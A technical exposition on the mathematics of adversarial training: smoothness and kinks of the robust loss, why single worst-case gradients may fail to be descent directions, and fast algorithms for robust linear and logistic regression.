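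When ε is large, the bound adds no information. If g is Lipschitz in θ with constant L, no gradient is longer than L, so two gradients differ by at most 2L. The jump term is therefore informative only if ε is below L/L_z. Xiao and colleagues use approximate smoothness to study performance on new data, and note that it does not improve the convergence rate over that for general non-smooth functions.

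The bound can be exact. For the artificial loss x sin θ with x = 1 and ε = 0.5, the robust loss is sin θ + 0.5|sin θ|, and its slope jumps from 0.5 to 1.5 at θ = 0. The derivative of the original loss with respect to θ is x cos θ, so L_z = 1 and the bound on the jump is 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1. In the logistic example with ε = 0.6, the bound is about 1.3 but the actual jump is only 0.6. The bound is loose there because it uses the sensitivity at the most sensitive point, about 1.1, while the sensitivity at the kink is 0.5.

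How non-smooth the robust risk is also depends on the norm of the attack. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) compares the usual attacks with sparse ones, which can change a limited number of input values by any amount. This limit is called an ℓ0 constraint, although ℓ0 is not a true norm. The paper gives common radii for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. From these radii we can calculate the largest Euclidean distance between two allowed perturbations, keeping all input values between 0 and 1.

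| Perturbation set | Common radius on CIFAR-10 | Largest Euclidean distance between two perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 3.5 |
| ℓ1 | 24 | 6.9 |
| ℓ0 | 360 values | 26.8 |

Zhong and colleagues find that the ℓ0 distance is the largest in every norm they use, and conclude that sparse attacks produce a more rugged robust loss. The distances support this conclusion only in the worst case, because the maximisers at nearby θ may be much closer together than the maximum distance the set allows.

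They also derive a version of the jump bound from assumptions on the logits, the scores a classifier gives to each class before converting them to probabilities. The constant in this version has an extra term, four times the logits' Lipschitz constant in θ. This term remains when ε = 0, even though the ordinary loss is smooth under their assumptions, so it comes from the method of proof and we shouldn't count it as part of the adversary's effect.

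### When the worst perturbation moves gradually

Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, argue that the jump bound does not prove that the robust loss is non-smooth, because it is only an upper limit. Its last step also leaves out how the worst perturbation depends on θ. If the worst perturbation moves at most C times as far as the parameters do, the bound becomes (L_θ + C L_z)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, and the robust loss is smooth.

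They are right about the bound, but kinks do exist, as the logistic example shows. Liu and colleagues argue separately that kinks arise because the robust gradient jumps wherever the worst input changes abruptly, provided the old and new inputs have different gradients.

Linear classifiers show both kinds of behaviour. With ℓ2 perturbations, the worst perturbation is parallel to w, so it turns gradually as w changes. Kanai and colleagues show that if two weight vectors both have length at least r, their worst perturbations differ by at most ε/r times the distance between the vectors. The robust loss is then smooth with constant L_θ + εL_z/r, which grows without limit as r approaches zero.

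With ℓ∞ perturbations, the worst perturbation is at a corner of a cube. When a weight changes sign, the perturbation jumps to another corner at a distance of 2ε. Between sign changes it doesn't move, so the robust loss is smooth with the same constant L_θ as the ordinary loss.

In a nonlinear model, the worst perturbation can also be inside the ball, at a peak of the loss as a function of the input. Kanai and colleagues show that the robust loss is then locally smooth, but that its smoothness constant can grow as the loss becomes flatter in the input. This is because a small change in θ can move a nearly flat peak much further than a sharp one. Methods that make a model robust by flattening its loss around the training inputs may therefore make the outer problem harder.

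If the loss is strongly concave in the input, meaning that it curves downwards by at least μ everywhere, it has only one peak. When θ changes, the peak moves at most L_z/μ times as far in Euclidean distance, so the robust loss is smooth with constant L_θ + L_z²/μ. Xiao and colleagues credit this smoothness result to Sinha and colleagues but say that the condition does not hold in practice. Without it, the loss can have several peaks. Each may move gradually, but when a different peak becomes the highest, the worst perturbation jumps to it and the robust loss has a kink.

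Experiments suggest that the worst perturbation is much more sensitive to some changes in θ than to others. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu and colleagues moved the parameters of trained image classifiers the same distance in two opposite directions and used PGD to find a perturbation at each end. The two perturbations stayed similar when the parameters moved along a random direction, but were much less similar when they moved along the direction in which the robust loss curves most. PGD may have found different local peaks at the two ends, so the true worst perturbation may have changed less than the PGD perturbations did.

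### Weak convexity

Smoothness limits how sharply a function can bend both upwards and downwards. Taking a maximum removes the limit on upward bending but keeps the one on downward bending. The proof has two steps:

1. For every fixed δ, g(θ, δ) + (L_θ/2)‖θ‖² is convex in θ, because an L_θ-Lipschitz gradient cannot bend g downwards by more than the added term bends it upwards.
2. The added term does not depend on δ, so φ(θ) + (L_θ/2)‖θ‖² is the maximum of these convex functions over δ, and is therefore convex.

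The robust loss is therefore weakly convex with constant L_θ, and so is the robust risk, because an average of convex functions is convex. The constant doesn't depend on L_z or the size of the kinks. It also doesn't change as ε increases, as long as L_θ remains valid for all inputs in the larger ball.

In the sine example, L_θ = 1.5, because the largest input the adversary can choose is 1.5. The robust loss sin θ + 0.5|sin θ| is not convex, but adding 0.75θ² makes it convex. The robust loss has a kink at every multiple of π, where its slope increases by 1. At θ = π, for example, the slope goes from −1.5 to −0.5. Weak convexity rules out kinks where the slope decreases, which the jump bound alone would allow.

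A weakly convex function also has a substitute for the subgradient inequality. If v is in the Clarke subdifferential at θ, then

φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) + v·(θ′ − θ) − (L_θ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

Convergence guarantees for non-convex adversarial training rely on this inequality.

For neural networks, a finite L_θ is already a strong assumption. Suppose a model multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b, and has the squared loss (abx − y)². This loss is infinitely differentiable, but its second derivative with respect to a is 2b²x², which grows without limit as b increases, so no single L_θ works for all parameters. We can still apply the results on a bounded region of parameters, with a constant that depends on the region.

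### Kinks from the network itself

The assumptions so far also exclude the rectified linear unit (ReLU), one of the most common components of neural networks. A ReLU computes max(u, 0) from its input u and has a kink at u = 0, so a network with ReLUs has a non-smooth loss even without an adversary. Liu and colleagues note that other units, such as sigmoid and tanh, do not cause this problem.

The kinks from ReLUs can bend upwards or downwards. For example, if a model has the score ReLU(θx), its hinge loss at x = 1 with label +1 is 1 − ReLU(θ) near θ = 0, and the slope falls from 0 to −1 there. Adding a multiple of θ² does not remove this kink, because θ² has slope zero at θ = 0. The loss is therefore not weakly convex, and in general neither is the robust loss of a ReLU network. The second step of the proof still works whenever the loss is weakly convex in θ with the same constant for every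 fixed input, which allows ReLUs whose kinks all bend upwards.

The robust loss is still Lipschitz, because this requires only that g is Lipschitz in θ. If δ₁ is a maximiser at θ₁, then

φ(θ₁) − φ(θ₂) ≤ g(θ₁, δ₁) − g(θ₂, δ₁) ≤ L‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

and swapping θ₁ and θ₂ gives the same limit in the other direction.

The jump bound survives in a weaker form. Liu and colleagues let the gradient of g jump by up to D_θ when the parameters change slightly and by up to D_z when the input does. The bound becomes

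L_θ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2L_z ε + D_θ + D_z

The last two terms do not shrink with ε. In the example with one ReLU, the slope jumps by 1 even without an adversary. While the unit is active, L_z = 1, so the adversary's term is 0.063 at ε = 8/255. When the radius is small, the kinks from the network can therefore be much larger than those from the adversary. In a wide network, each unit contributes only a small part of the score, so the ratio may be different.

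Xiao and colleagues defend the smoothness assumption by citing results showing that networks with very many parameters have a semi-smooth loss, which roughly means it satisfies the inequalities for smooth functions up to a small error. These results make the assumption more plausible for such networks but do not establish exact smoothness.

Danskin's theorem no longer applies directly, because g may not be differentiable in θ at a maximiser. Liang and colleagues instead use a more general form of Clarke's version, which replaces each gradient in the convex hull with the Clarke subdifferential of g in θ. Besides some continuity conditions, it requires g to be Clarke regular, meaning that its ordinary directional derivatives exist and equal the Clarke ones. Kinks that bend upwards are regular, but those that bend downwards are not. For example, at zero in the positive direction, 1 − ReLU(θ)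 has an ordinary derivative of −1 and a Clarke derivative of 0, so the theorem does not cover every ReLU network.

Kinks can matter in practice under adversarial perturbations, even though the parameters are unlikely to land exactly on one when the inputs are fixed. The adversary chooses the input to maximise the loss. The loss of a ReLU network is often piecewise linear in the input, or close to it, and such a function can peak exactly where two pieces meet.

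Suppose the score is |x − θ|, which two ReLUs can compute, and the loss is the hinge loss for the label +1. For x = 0 and ε = 0.5, the adversary can move the input to θ whenever θ is between −0.5 and 0.5. The score is then zero and the loss is 1, its highest possible value. The robust loss is therefore constant on this interval and has zero slope inside it. But with the worst input held fixed, the loss has a downward kink at the current θ, where its Clarke subdifferential is [−1, 1]. If PGD stops slightly to one side of the peak, the computed slope is 1 or −1 instead of 0.

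## Does the gradient at a worst-case perturbation always lower the robust loss?

Adversarial training moves the parameters θ against the gradient ∇g(θ, δ̄) at a worst-case perturbation δ̄. If δ̄ is the only maximiser, this gradient is also the gradient of the robust loss φ, so a short enough step lowers φ unless the gradient is zero. If there are several maximisers, the step can raise φ, however short it is.

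In an appendix to their 2017 paper, Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary of Danskin's theorem that if δ̄ is any maximiser and ∇g(θ, δ̄) is not zero, then −∇g(θ, δ̄) is a descent direction, meaning that φ falls when θ takes a small enough step that way. They used the corollary to justify training on PGD examples. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues showed with a counterexample that the corollary is false.

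### The error in the proof

The proof sets h = ∇g(θ, δ̄) and applies Danskin's theorem in the direction h:

φ′(θ; h) = max { h·∇g(θ, δ) : δ is a maximiser at θ } ≥ h·h > 0

This is correct, and it shows that φ rises along h. The proof's conclusion that φ falls along −h would follow if φ were differentiable, because the slopes in opposite directions would then have opposite signs. But at a kink, a function can rise in both directions.

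To find the slope along −h, we have to apply the theorem to −h itself:

φ′(θ; −h) = −min { h·∇g(θ, δ) : δ is a maximiser at θ }

The slope is negative only if h·∇g(θ, δ) is positive for every maximiser δ. The proof checks this for δ̄ alone.

*Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023), a lecture course by one of Latorre's co-authors, gives a short counterexample. The maximum of uδ over δ between −1 and 1 is |u|. At u = 0 every δ is a maximiser, and δ = 1 gives the gradient 1, but stepping against that gradient makes u negative and raises |u|. This refutes the corollary, though no direction could have lowered the loss, because u = 0 is already the minimum.

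### A counterexample away from the minimum

A linear model with two weights shows that the step can go wrong even where a descent direction exists. Take the loss −y w·(x + δ) with x = (0, 1.5), y = 1 and ε = 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. The robust loss is

φ(w) = |w₁| + |w₂| − 1.5w₂

At w = (0, 1) the robust loss equals −0.5. The adversary must choose δ₂ = −1, but δ₁ can be anything from −1 to 1 because the first weight is zero. The gradient at such a maximiser is (−δ₁, −0.5). Subtracting t times this gradient from w changes the robust loss by (|δ₁| − 0.25)t.

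| Maximiser δ | Gradient | Change in robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | (1, −0.5) | +0.75t |
| (−0.5, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | +0.25t |
| (−0.25, −1) | (0.25, −0.5) | 0 |
| (0, −1) | (0, −0.5) | −0.25t |

With δ = (−1, −1), the step moves w to (−t, 1 + 0.5t). The loss at that perturbation falls by 1.25t, but the loss at the corner (1, −1) rises by 0.75t and becomes the new maximum. These changes are exact for every positive t, so reducing the step size does not help.

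The outcome depends on how the attack breaks the tie. FGSM moves each coordinate by the sign of its slope. The first coordinate's slope is zero, so FGSM returns (0, −1) and the descent step lowers the robust loss. PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball, and its steps also leave the first coordinate unchanged, so δ₁ keeps its random starting value. If that value is uniform between −1 and 1, the descent step raises the robust loss with probability 3/4.

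### Combining several perturbations

The shortest subgradient at w = (0, 1) is (0, −0.5), and stepping against it lowers the loss. The same is true at any point where the shortest subgradient is nonzero. Let v∗ be the shortest vector in the convex hull of the maximisers' gradients. Every other vector v in the hull satisfies v·v∗ ≥ ‖v∗‖², because otherwise moving from v∗ towards v would give a shorter vector. By Danskin's theorem, the slope of φ along −v∗ is therefore at most −‖v∗‖². If v∗ is zero, no direction has a negative slope.

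Latorre and colleagues base their method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), on this use of all the maximisers. It has four steps:

1. Compute M adversarial perturbations instead of one.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at each of them.
3. Find the weighted average of these M gradients that gives the steepest descent, which is the shortest one.
4. Rescale the result to a fixed length and move the parameters against it.

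In the linear example, the perturbations (−1, −1) and (1, −1) give the gradients (1, −0.5) and (−1, −0.5). Their equal-weight average is (0, −0.5), the descent direction we wanted. Using either gradient alone would have raised the loss.

The extra perturbations require much more computation. When Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a seven-step PGD attack, each update took eight gradient computations, seven for the attack and one for the parameters. With M = 10, each update using the same attack would take 80. It would also need to store ten gradients and solve a small optimisation problem to find the weights.

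In his doctoral thesis, Latorre Gomez calls the method the "first theoretically correct descent method for Adversarial Training". The guarantee holds if the M perturbations represent all the maximisers well enough, which a finite sample may not do. In the example, random starts fail if the values of δ₁ all have the same sign and are more than 0.25 from zero. This has probability 2 × 0.375ᴹ, which is 75% for one start, 28% for two and 1.5% for five. A model with many weights at kinks would need more starts, since averages of M gradients lie in a space of at most M − 1 dimensions. For a neural network, PGD may also fail to find any true maximisers.

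### Results on images

Latorre and colleagues report that DDi gave better directions than PGD in their experiments. Cevher's lecture shows the comparison on a small synthetic problem and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image network. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose more steeply early in training with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable. In the abstract of their accepted version, Latorre and colleagues limit the claim about early training to networks with smooth activations and without batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using their mean and spread across the minibatch.

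They also admit that PGD still does better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, and that current theory cannot explain why. The theory does not cover such networks, because ReLUs violate the differentiability condition in Danskin's theorem. Batch normalisation also makes the loss on one training example depend on the other examples in the minibatch, so the inner problem no longer separates into one problem per example. Even a correct theorem about smooth losses therefore gives little basis for predicting which method should do better on these networks.

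Cevher's plot compares the methods by epoch, or pass through the training data, but an epoch of DDi takes roughly M times as much computation as an epoch of PGD with the same attack. So even with its early advantage per epoch, DDi can make slower progress per hour.

### Results on text

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, a later study that Cevher co-wrote, found a problem with DDi's rescaling step. The step made text classifiers give their predicted class a probability of nearly 100% on almost every input. Editing a word then barely changes the probabilities, so attacks that use them to search for successful edits get little guidance and fail more often, even when such edits exist.

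*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* separates the effects by adding the rescaling step to other training methods. The table gives a DeBERTa language model's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews without an attack, under an attack that replaces words (PWWS), and under one that alters characters (DeepWordBug).

| Training | No attack | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
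| Ordinary | 89.0% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary, confidence raised after training | 89.0% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Ordinary with rescaled gradients | 88.6% | 53.0% | 59.1% |
| PGD | 88.2% | 26.7% | 26.1% |
| PGD with rescaled gradients | 88.6% | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| DDi | 87.9% | 61.1% | 66.7% |

Raising the confidence after training multiplies all the class scores by the same positive number. The highest score stays the highest, so the model makes the same prediction on every input and is no more robust. Its accuracy under attack still tripled, which means that the attacks were failing to find existing errors. The study reports that correcting the confidence before attacking removes most of the apparent gain.

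DDi did no better than PGD with rescaled gradients, which uses a single perturbation, so these experiments give no evidence that combining gradients improved robustness. They do not show that rescaling also explains the gains on CIFAR-10, because image attacks follow the gradient over continuous pixel values and the networks were different. A convincing test of DDi on images would have to apply the same rescaling to PGD.

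### Progress without descent

In convex optimisation, a step can raise the loss and still be useful. Suppose φ is convex, v is any subgradient at w, and u is a point with a lower loss, such as a minimiser. After the step w⁺ = w − tv, the squared distance to u is

‖w⁺ − u‖² = ‖w − u‖² − 2t v·(w − u) + t²‖v‖²

The subgradient inequality says that v·(w − u) is at least φ(w) − φ(u), so

‖w⁺ − u‖² ≤ ‖w − u‖² − 2t[φ(w) − φ(u)] + t²‖v‖²

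Suppose the robust loss φ is convex and u is a point with lower loss than w. Moving from w to w − tv, where v is any nonzero subgradient of φ at w, reduces the distance to u whenever 0 < t < 2[φ(w) − φ(u)] / ‖v‖². This applies to adversarial training of linear models with a convex loss, where the gradient at any worst-case perturbation is a subgradient of φ.

We can check this on the linear example. Its loss has no minimum, because increasing w₂ always lowers it, so we use u = (0, 3), which has a robust loss of −1.5, as the target. A step with t = 0.4 against (1, −0.5) takes w from (0, 1) to (−0.4, 1.2). The robust loss rises from −0.5 to −0.2, but the distance to u falls from 2 to 1.84.

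At the new point, w₁ is negative, so the worst perturbation is (1, −1) and the gradient is (−1, −0.5). Another step with t = 0.4 takes w to (0, 1.4), where the robust loss is −0.7. Two steps against the smallest subgradient, (0, −0.5), lead to the same point. The step that raised the loss did not slow progress here, because the next step reversed its change to w₁ and kept its change to w₂.

Near a minimiser, the gap φ(w) − φ(u) is small, so the permitted step is small too. This is why subgradient methods use decreasing steps and often return the best or average parameters instead of the last ones. Latorre and colleagues are right that the corollary is false, but this does not invalidate the training method for convex losses. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent does not lower the full training loss at every step either, because each step uses only a minibatch.

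### Why convexity matters here

The distance argument relies on the subgradient inequality, which compares φ at the current point with φ at a point that may be far away. A non-convex loss need not satisfy this inequality. Suppose a loss agrees with the linear example around w = (0, 1) but has its minimum at (0, −3). The step with t = 0.4 against (1, −0.5) still raises the loss by 0.3, and it also increases the distance to the minimiser from 4 to 4.22. A step against (0, −0.5) moves away from the minimiser too, but it lowers the loss. A true descent direction is therefore more useful when the loss is not convex.

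If the loss is weakly convex with constant L_θ, a weaker version of the distance inequality survives:

‖w⁺ − u‖² ≤ (1 + tL_θ)‖w − u‖² − 2t[φ(w) − φ(u)] + t²‖v‖²

The step is guaranteed to move closer to u only if φ(w) − φ(u) exceeds (L_θ/2)‖w − u‖² + (t/2)‖v‖². In the example, the loss at u = (0, 3) is lower by 1 and the squared distance is 4. With L_θ = 1, the right-hand side is more than 2, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Convergence proofs for weakly convex losses use the Moreau envelope, a smooth approximation of the loss, and show only that the parameters get close to a nearly stationary point.

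### Exact ties and near ties

Exact ties that cause kinks are rare in the sense that parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never land on a kink. This is because φ is locally Lipschitz, and therefore differentiable everywhere except on a set of zero volume. Mądry and colleagues make a similar argument about kinks from ReLUs.

However, training does not choose parameters at random. Training for linear models often starts at w = 0, where every perturbation is a maximiser. With ℓ∞ perturbations, many of the best model's weights can be exactly zero, so training moves towards the kinks and keeps crossing them.

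A step also has a finite length, so a near tie can do the same damage as an exact one. Let v be the gradient at the worst perturbation, and let v′ be the gradient at another perturbation whose loss is lower by Δ. A step of −tv changes the loss at the other perturbation by about −t v·v′. If v·v′ is negative, the robust loss ends up higher than it started once

t > Δ / (−v·v′)

At w = (0.01, 1) in the linear example, the worst perturbation is unique and its negative gradient is a descent direction. But the loss at the opposite corner is only 0.02 lower, and v·v′ = −0.75, so any step size t above 0.027 raises the robust loss. With t = 0.4, it rises from −0.49 to −0.21.

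Image classifiers seem to have many perturbations that are nearly tied for worst. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss dipped along the line between two of them, so they were separate peaks. In the seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher presents the same pattern and concludes that optimised perturbations are "typically not unique".

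This makes small values of Δ plausible, but a step is harmful only if v·v′ is also negative, which cannot be inferred from the distance between the perturbations. For example, two very different perturbations may both make a network mistake a cat for a dog. A step against the parameter gradient at one may then raise the score for "cat" at both, which would lower both losses.

Cevher says in his lecture that the lack of descent "does not seem to matter" in practice. Mądry and colleagues likewise saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training. On CIFAR-10 it dropped sharply whenever they reduced the step size. Steps that jump back and forth across kinks would produce such drops, but so would minibatch noise.

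Averaging over a minibatch may partly explain why single perturbations work so well. If a minibatch contains 16 copies of the example at w = (0, 1), and PGD attacks each copy from its own random start, the 16 values of δ₁ partly cancel. The average gradient then fails to be a descent direction in only about 8% of cases, compared with 75% for a single copy. Momentum, which averages gradients over successive steps, can cancel opposing gradients in a similar way. This cancellation is directly relevant to ℓ∞ attacks on linear models, where a zero weight creates a tie for every training example at once. In a neural network, the examples may tie at different parameters and the perturbations PGD finds may not be symmetric, so the gradients may not cancel as well.

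## How can robust linear models be trained accurately and fast?

The robust risk of a linear model is convex and has an explicit formula, so we can get as close to its minimum as we like. The amount of computation needed depends mainly on how a method handles the points where the risk is not differentiable.

### The subgradient method

The simplest method computes a subgradient v of the robust risk F and moves the weights from w to w − sv, where s is the step size. For ℓ∞ perturbations, this is the same as training on FGSM examples, because FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for a linear model.

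Let u minimise F. By the distance inequality for convex functions, the squared distance to u falls by at least 2s[F(w) − F(u)] − s²‖v‖² at each step.

Suppose the starting point is at distance D from u and no subgradient is longer than G. When we add up the inequalities for k steps, the intermediate distances cancel. The best of the k points has at most the average gap F(w) − F(u), so its gap is at most

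D²/(2sk) + sG²/2

More steps reduce only the first term, so s has to be smaller when k is larger. Choosing s = D/(G√k) makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of DG/√k.

This O(1/√k) rate is slow. If DG = 1, the bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 after 10,000 steps and 0.001 after a million. For robust logistic regression with ℓ∞ perturbations and d features, G is at most the length of the longest input plus ε√d, so the bound also gets worse as features are added. For the robust squared loss, subgradients grow with the weights, so the argument works only if the weights stay in a bounded region.

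No method that uses only subgradients can beat this rate on every Lipschitz convex function with many variables. A faster method has to use the formula for the robust loss.

### General-purpose solvers

One way to use the formula is to replace every kink with an extra variable and some constraints. Khim and Loh propose minimising the robust hinge risk directly, since it is convex. For ℓ∞ perturbations, we can write this as a linear program:

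minimise Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ξᵢ ≥ 0, ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ + t, t ≥ ε Σⱼ uⱼ, −uⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ

Lowering uⱼ, t and ξᵢ as far as the constraints allow never raises the objective. At the minimum we can therefore take uⱼ = |wⱼ|, t = ε‖w‖₁ and ξᵢ equal to the robust hinge loss. The reformulated problem has a linear objective and linear constraints. For ℓ2 perturbations, the constraint on t becomes t ≥ ε‖w‖₂, which describes a cone, so the problem is a conic program. Packages such as CVXPY do this translation automatically and pass the result to a standard solver.

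Khim and Loh suggest a second algorithm, which adds ε‖w‖∗γ to the ordinary hinge risk, where γ is a guess at the fraction of examples whose worst margin is below 1. The algorithm tries γ = 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 and keeps the best result. For ℓ2 perturbations, each trial is essentially a support vector machine, so existing software can solve it. But the algorithm has to solve n + 1 convex problems and only minimises an upper bound on the robust hinge risk, whereas the direct approach minimises the risk itself by solving one problem.

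General-purpose solvers usually give accurate answers, but they scale poorly. The translated problem has variables for every example as well as every feature, and the solver doesn't use the structure of the original problem.

### Moving the norm into a constraint

In robust logistic regression, only the norm ‖w‖∗ causes kinks. Ribeiro and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on algorithms, therefore add just one variable, t, to take its place:

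minimise R(w, t) = (1/n) Σᵢ h(yᵢ w·xᵢ − ρt)

subject to ρt ≥ ε‖w‖∗

Here h(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic loss and ρ is a fixed positive number that sets the scale of t.

This problem has the same minimum value and the same best weights as minimising the robust logistic risk. For a fixed w, R increases with t because h decreases as its argument grows, so the best t is the smallest one allowed, ε‖w‖∗/ρ. Putting this value into R gives the robust logistic risk at w.

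The new objective is smooth because the argument of h is linear in w and t together. The objective and the set of allowed points are both convex. The kinks of the norm are now on the boundary of this set and no longer affect the objective's gradient.

We can also calculate how smooth R is. The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, the gradient of R is Lipschitz with constant

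L ≤ ½ max(λ, ρ²)

If ρ² ≤ λ, a step size of 2/λ is therefore safe. The paper states this for every h with a 1-Lipschitz derivative, but the factor ½ needs the stronger bound of 1/4. The paper also recommends ρ = (1/√n) Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖₂ and states that this satisfies ρ² ≤ λ, which is not always true. For two perpendicular inputs of length 1, this choice gives ρ² = 2, but λ = 0.5. Setting ρ = √λ avoids the problem.

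The same reformulation works for any smooth, convex h that never increases, such as the squared hinge loss. It does not make the ordinary hinge loss smooth, because that loss itself has a kink.

### Projecting onto the constraint

A gradient step on R can violate the constraint. Projected gradient descent corrects this by moving the parameters to the nearest allowed point after every step. PGD attacks apply the same method to the input instead of the parameters.

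Suppose a step leads to (w̃, t̃), which violates the constraint. For ℓ2 perturbations, the nearest allowed point has

t = ε(ρ‖w̃‖₂ + εt̃) / (ε² + ρ²)

and w is w̃ rescaled to length ρt/ε. If the formula gives a negative t, the nearest point is w = 0, t = 0.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the constraint contains the ℓ1 norm. To find the projection, we minimise half the squared distance to (w̃, t̃) plus a multiplier λ′ times the violation ε‖w‖₁ − ρt. The result is

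wⱼ = sign(w̃ⱼ) max(|w̃ⱼ| − ελ′, 0) and t = t̃ + ρλ′

so every weight shrinks by the same amount and stops if it reaches zero. The multiplier has to make the constraint hold with equality:

ε Σⱼ max(|w̃ⱼ| − ελ′, 0) = ρ(t̃ + ρλ′)

As λ′ increases, the left side falls and the right side rises, so there is one solution, which we can find by sorting the weights.

For example, take w̃ = (2, −0.1), t̃ = 0.25, ρ = 1 and ε = 0.5. The constraint requires t ≥ 1.05, so this point is not allowed. The equation gives λ′ = 0.6, and the projection is w = (1.7, 0), t = 0.85, which sets the second weight to exactly zero. The ℓ2 projection of the same point is w = (1.70, −0.085), t = 0.85, which shrinks both weights by 15%.

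Ribeiro and colleagues omit the factor ρ/ε from the equation for λ′ in their main text but include it in their appendix. In the example, omitting the factor gives w = (1.42, 0) and t = 1.42. This point satisfies the constraint but is about twice as far from (w̃, t̃) as the true projection.

Projection adds little computation to a full gradient step. Computing the gradient takes about nd operations, while the ℓ2 projection takes about d and the ℓ∞ projection about d log d. The paper gives no projection for ℓ1 perturbations and leaves other norms to future work.

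### Faster rates

On a smooth convex function, projected gradient descent with step size 1/L reduces the gap to the minimum value to O(1/k) after k steps. Adding momentum improves this to O(1/k²). The accelerated method first moves a little further in the direction of the previous step, then takes a projected gradient step from there.

| Method | Examples per step | Gap after k steps |
|---|---|---|
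| Subgradient method on the original risk | all | O(1/√k) |
| Projected gradient descent on R | all | O(1/k) |
| Accelerated projected gradient descent on R | all | O(1/k²) |
| Stochastic subgradient method on the original risk | one | O(1/√k) |
| Stochastic gradient descent on R | one | O(1/√k) |
| SAGA on R | one | O((L + n)/k) |

If the constants were all 1, a gap of 0.0001 would take 100 million subgradient steps, 10,000 projected gradient steps or 100 accelerated ones.

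Smoothness alone doesn't improve the rate of stochastic gradient descent, because the gradient from one random example is noisy even at the minimum. SAGA gradually removes this noise. It stores the last gradient it computed for each example, along with the average of these gradients. When it draws an example again, it corrects the average by the difference between the new gradient and the old one. As the weights converge, the stored gradients become accurate and the noise disappears. For a linear model, the gradient for example i is a number times the fixed vector (yᵢxᵢ, −ρ), so SAGA needs to store only one number per example.

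Because SAGA's bound contains n, it guarantees little during the first pass through the data. In practice SAGA can do much better, because it converges geometrically when the objective is strongly convex. On MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits, Ribeiro and colleagues found that SAGA's gap shrank by a roughly constant factor per pass. Training on FGSM examples converged more slowly than the new methods, both with full gradients and with single examples.

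A smooth objective also allows a line search, which tries a long step and halves it until the objective falls enough. The paper recommends SAGA for large datasets and the accelerated method with a line search for smaller ones. However, each pass of the paper's SAGA code was slow because it computed a projection for every example in pure Python.

### Regression as repeated ridge regression

The robust squared loss, (|r| + ε‖w‖∗)², has extra kinks wherever a residual r is zero. We could replace each |rᵢ| with another variable, but the constraints would then involve every training example, and projecting onto them would be a large quadratic program in itself. Ribeiro and colleagues use an identity instead. For positive numbers aⱼ,

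(Σⱼ aⱼ)² = min Σⱼ aⱼ²/ηⱼ

where the minimum is over positive ηⱼ that sum to 1. The set of such ηⱼ is called the simplex. To prove the identity, write aⱼ as (aⱼ/√ηⱼ) × √ηⱼ and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

(Σⱼ aⱼ)² ≤ (Σⱼ aⱼ²/ηⱼ)(Σⱼ ηⱼ) = Σⱼ aⱼ²/ηⱼ

The two sides are equal when each ηⱼ is proportional to aⱼ, that is, when ηⱼ = aⱼ/Σₗ aₗ.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the robust loss of example i is the square of

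Sᵢ = |rᵢ| + ε|w₁| + … + ε|w_d|

The identity turns this square of a sum into a sum of squares:

Sᵢ² = min [rᵢ²/ηᵢ₀ + Σⱼ ε²wⱼ²/ηᵢⱼ]

The minimum is at ηᵢ₀ = |rᵢ|/Sᵢ and ηᵢⱼ = ε|wⱼ|/Sᵢ. If we hold these values fixed and add up the examples, the best w minimises

Σᵢ cᵢrᵢ² + Σⱼ γⱼwⱼ²

with

cᵢ = Sᵢ/|rᵢ| and γⱼ = (ε/|wⱼ|) Σᵢ Sᵢ

This is ridge regression with a separate importance cᵢ for each example and a separate penalty γⱼ for each weight. The algorithm solves it, recomputes cᵢ and γⱼ from the new w, and repeats. Each step minimises the same function over different variables, so the robust risk never increases.

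The formulas also show how the algorithm produces the exact fits and sparse weights typical of robust regression. Since cᵢ = 1 + ε‖w‖₁/|rᵢ|, an example the model already fits well counts for more in the next round, which pulls its residual closer to zero. Similarly, a small weight gets a large penalty and shrinks further.

For ℓ2 perturbations there are only two terms, |rᵢ| and ε‖w‖₂. The formula for cᵢ has the same form, and the penalty is (ε/‖w‖₂) Σᵢ Sᵢ for every weight.

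### A small example

For two examples with x = 1 and targets 2 and 0, a single weight w, and ε = 0.25, ordinary least squares gives w = 1, with residuals 1 and −1. The robust risk at this weight is 1.25² = 1.5625.

Both Sᵢ are 1.25, so c₁ = c₂ = 1.25 and γ = 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625. The ridge problem is to minimise

1.25(2 − w)² + 1.25w² + 0.625w²

and its solution is w = 2.5/3.125 = 0.8. The robust risk falls to 1.48.

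At w = 0.8 the residuals are 1.2 and −0.8, so c₁ = 1.17, c₂ = 1.25 and γ = 0.75. The second update gives w = 0.737 and the third gives 0.716. The exact minimiser is 12/17, or about 0.706, so each update cuts the remaining distance to it by about two-thirds.

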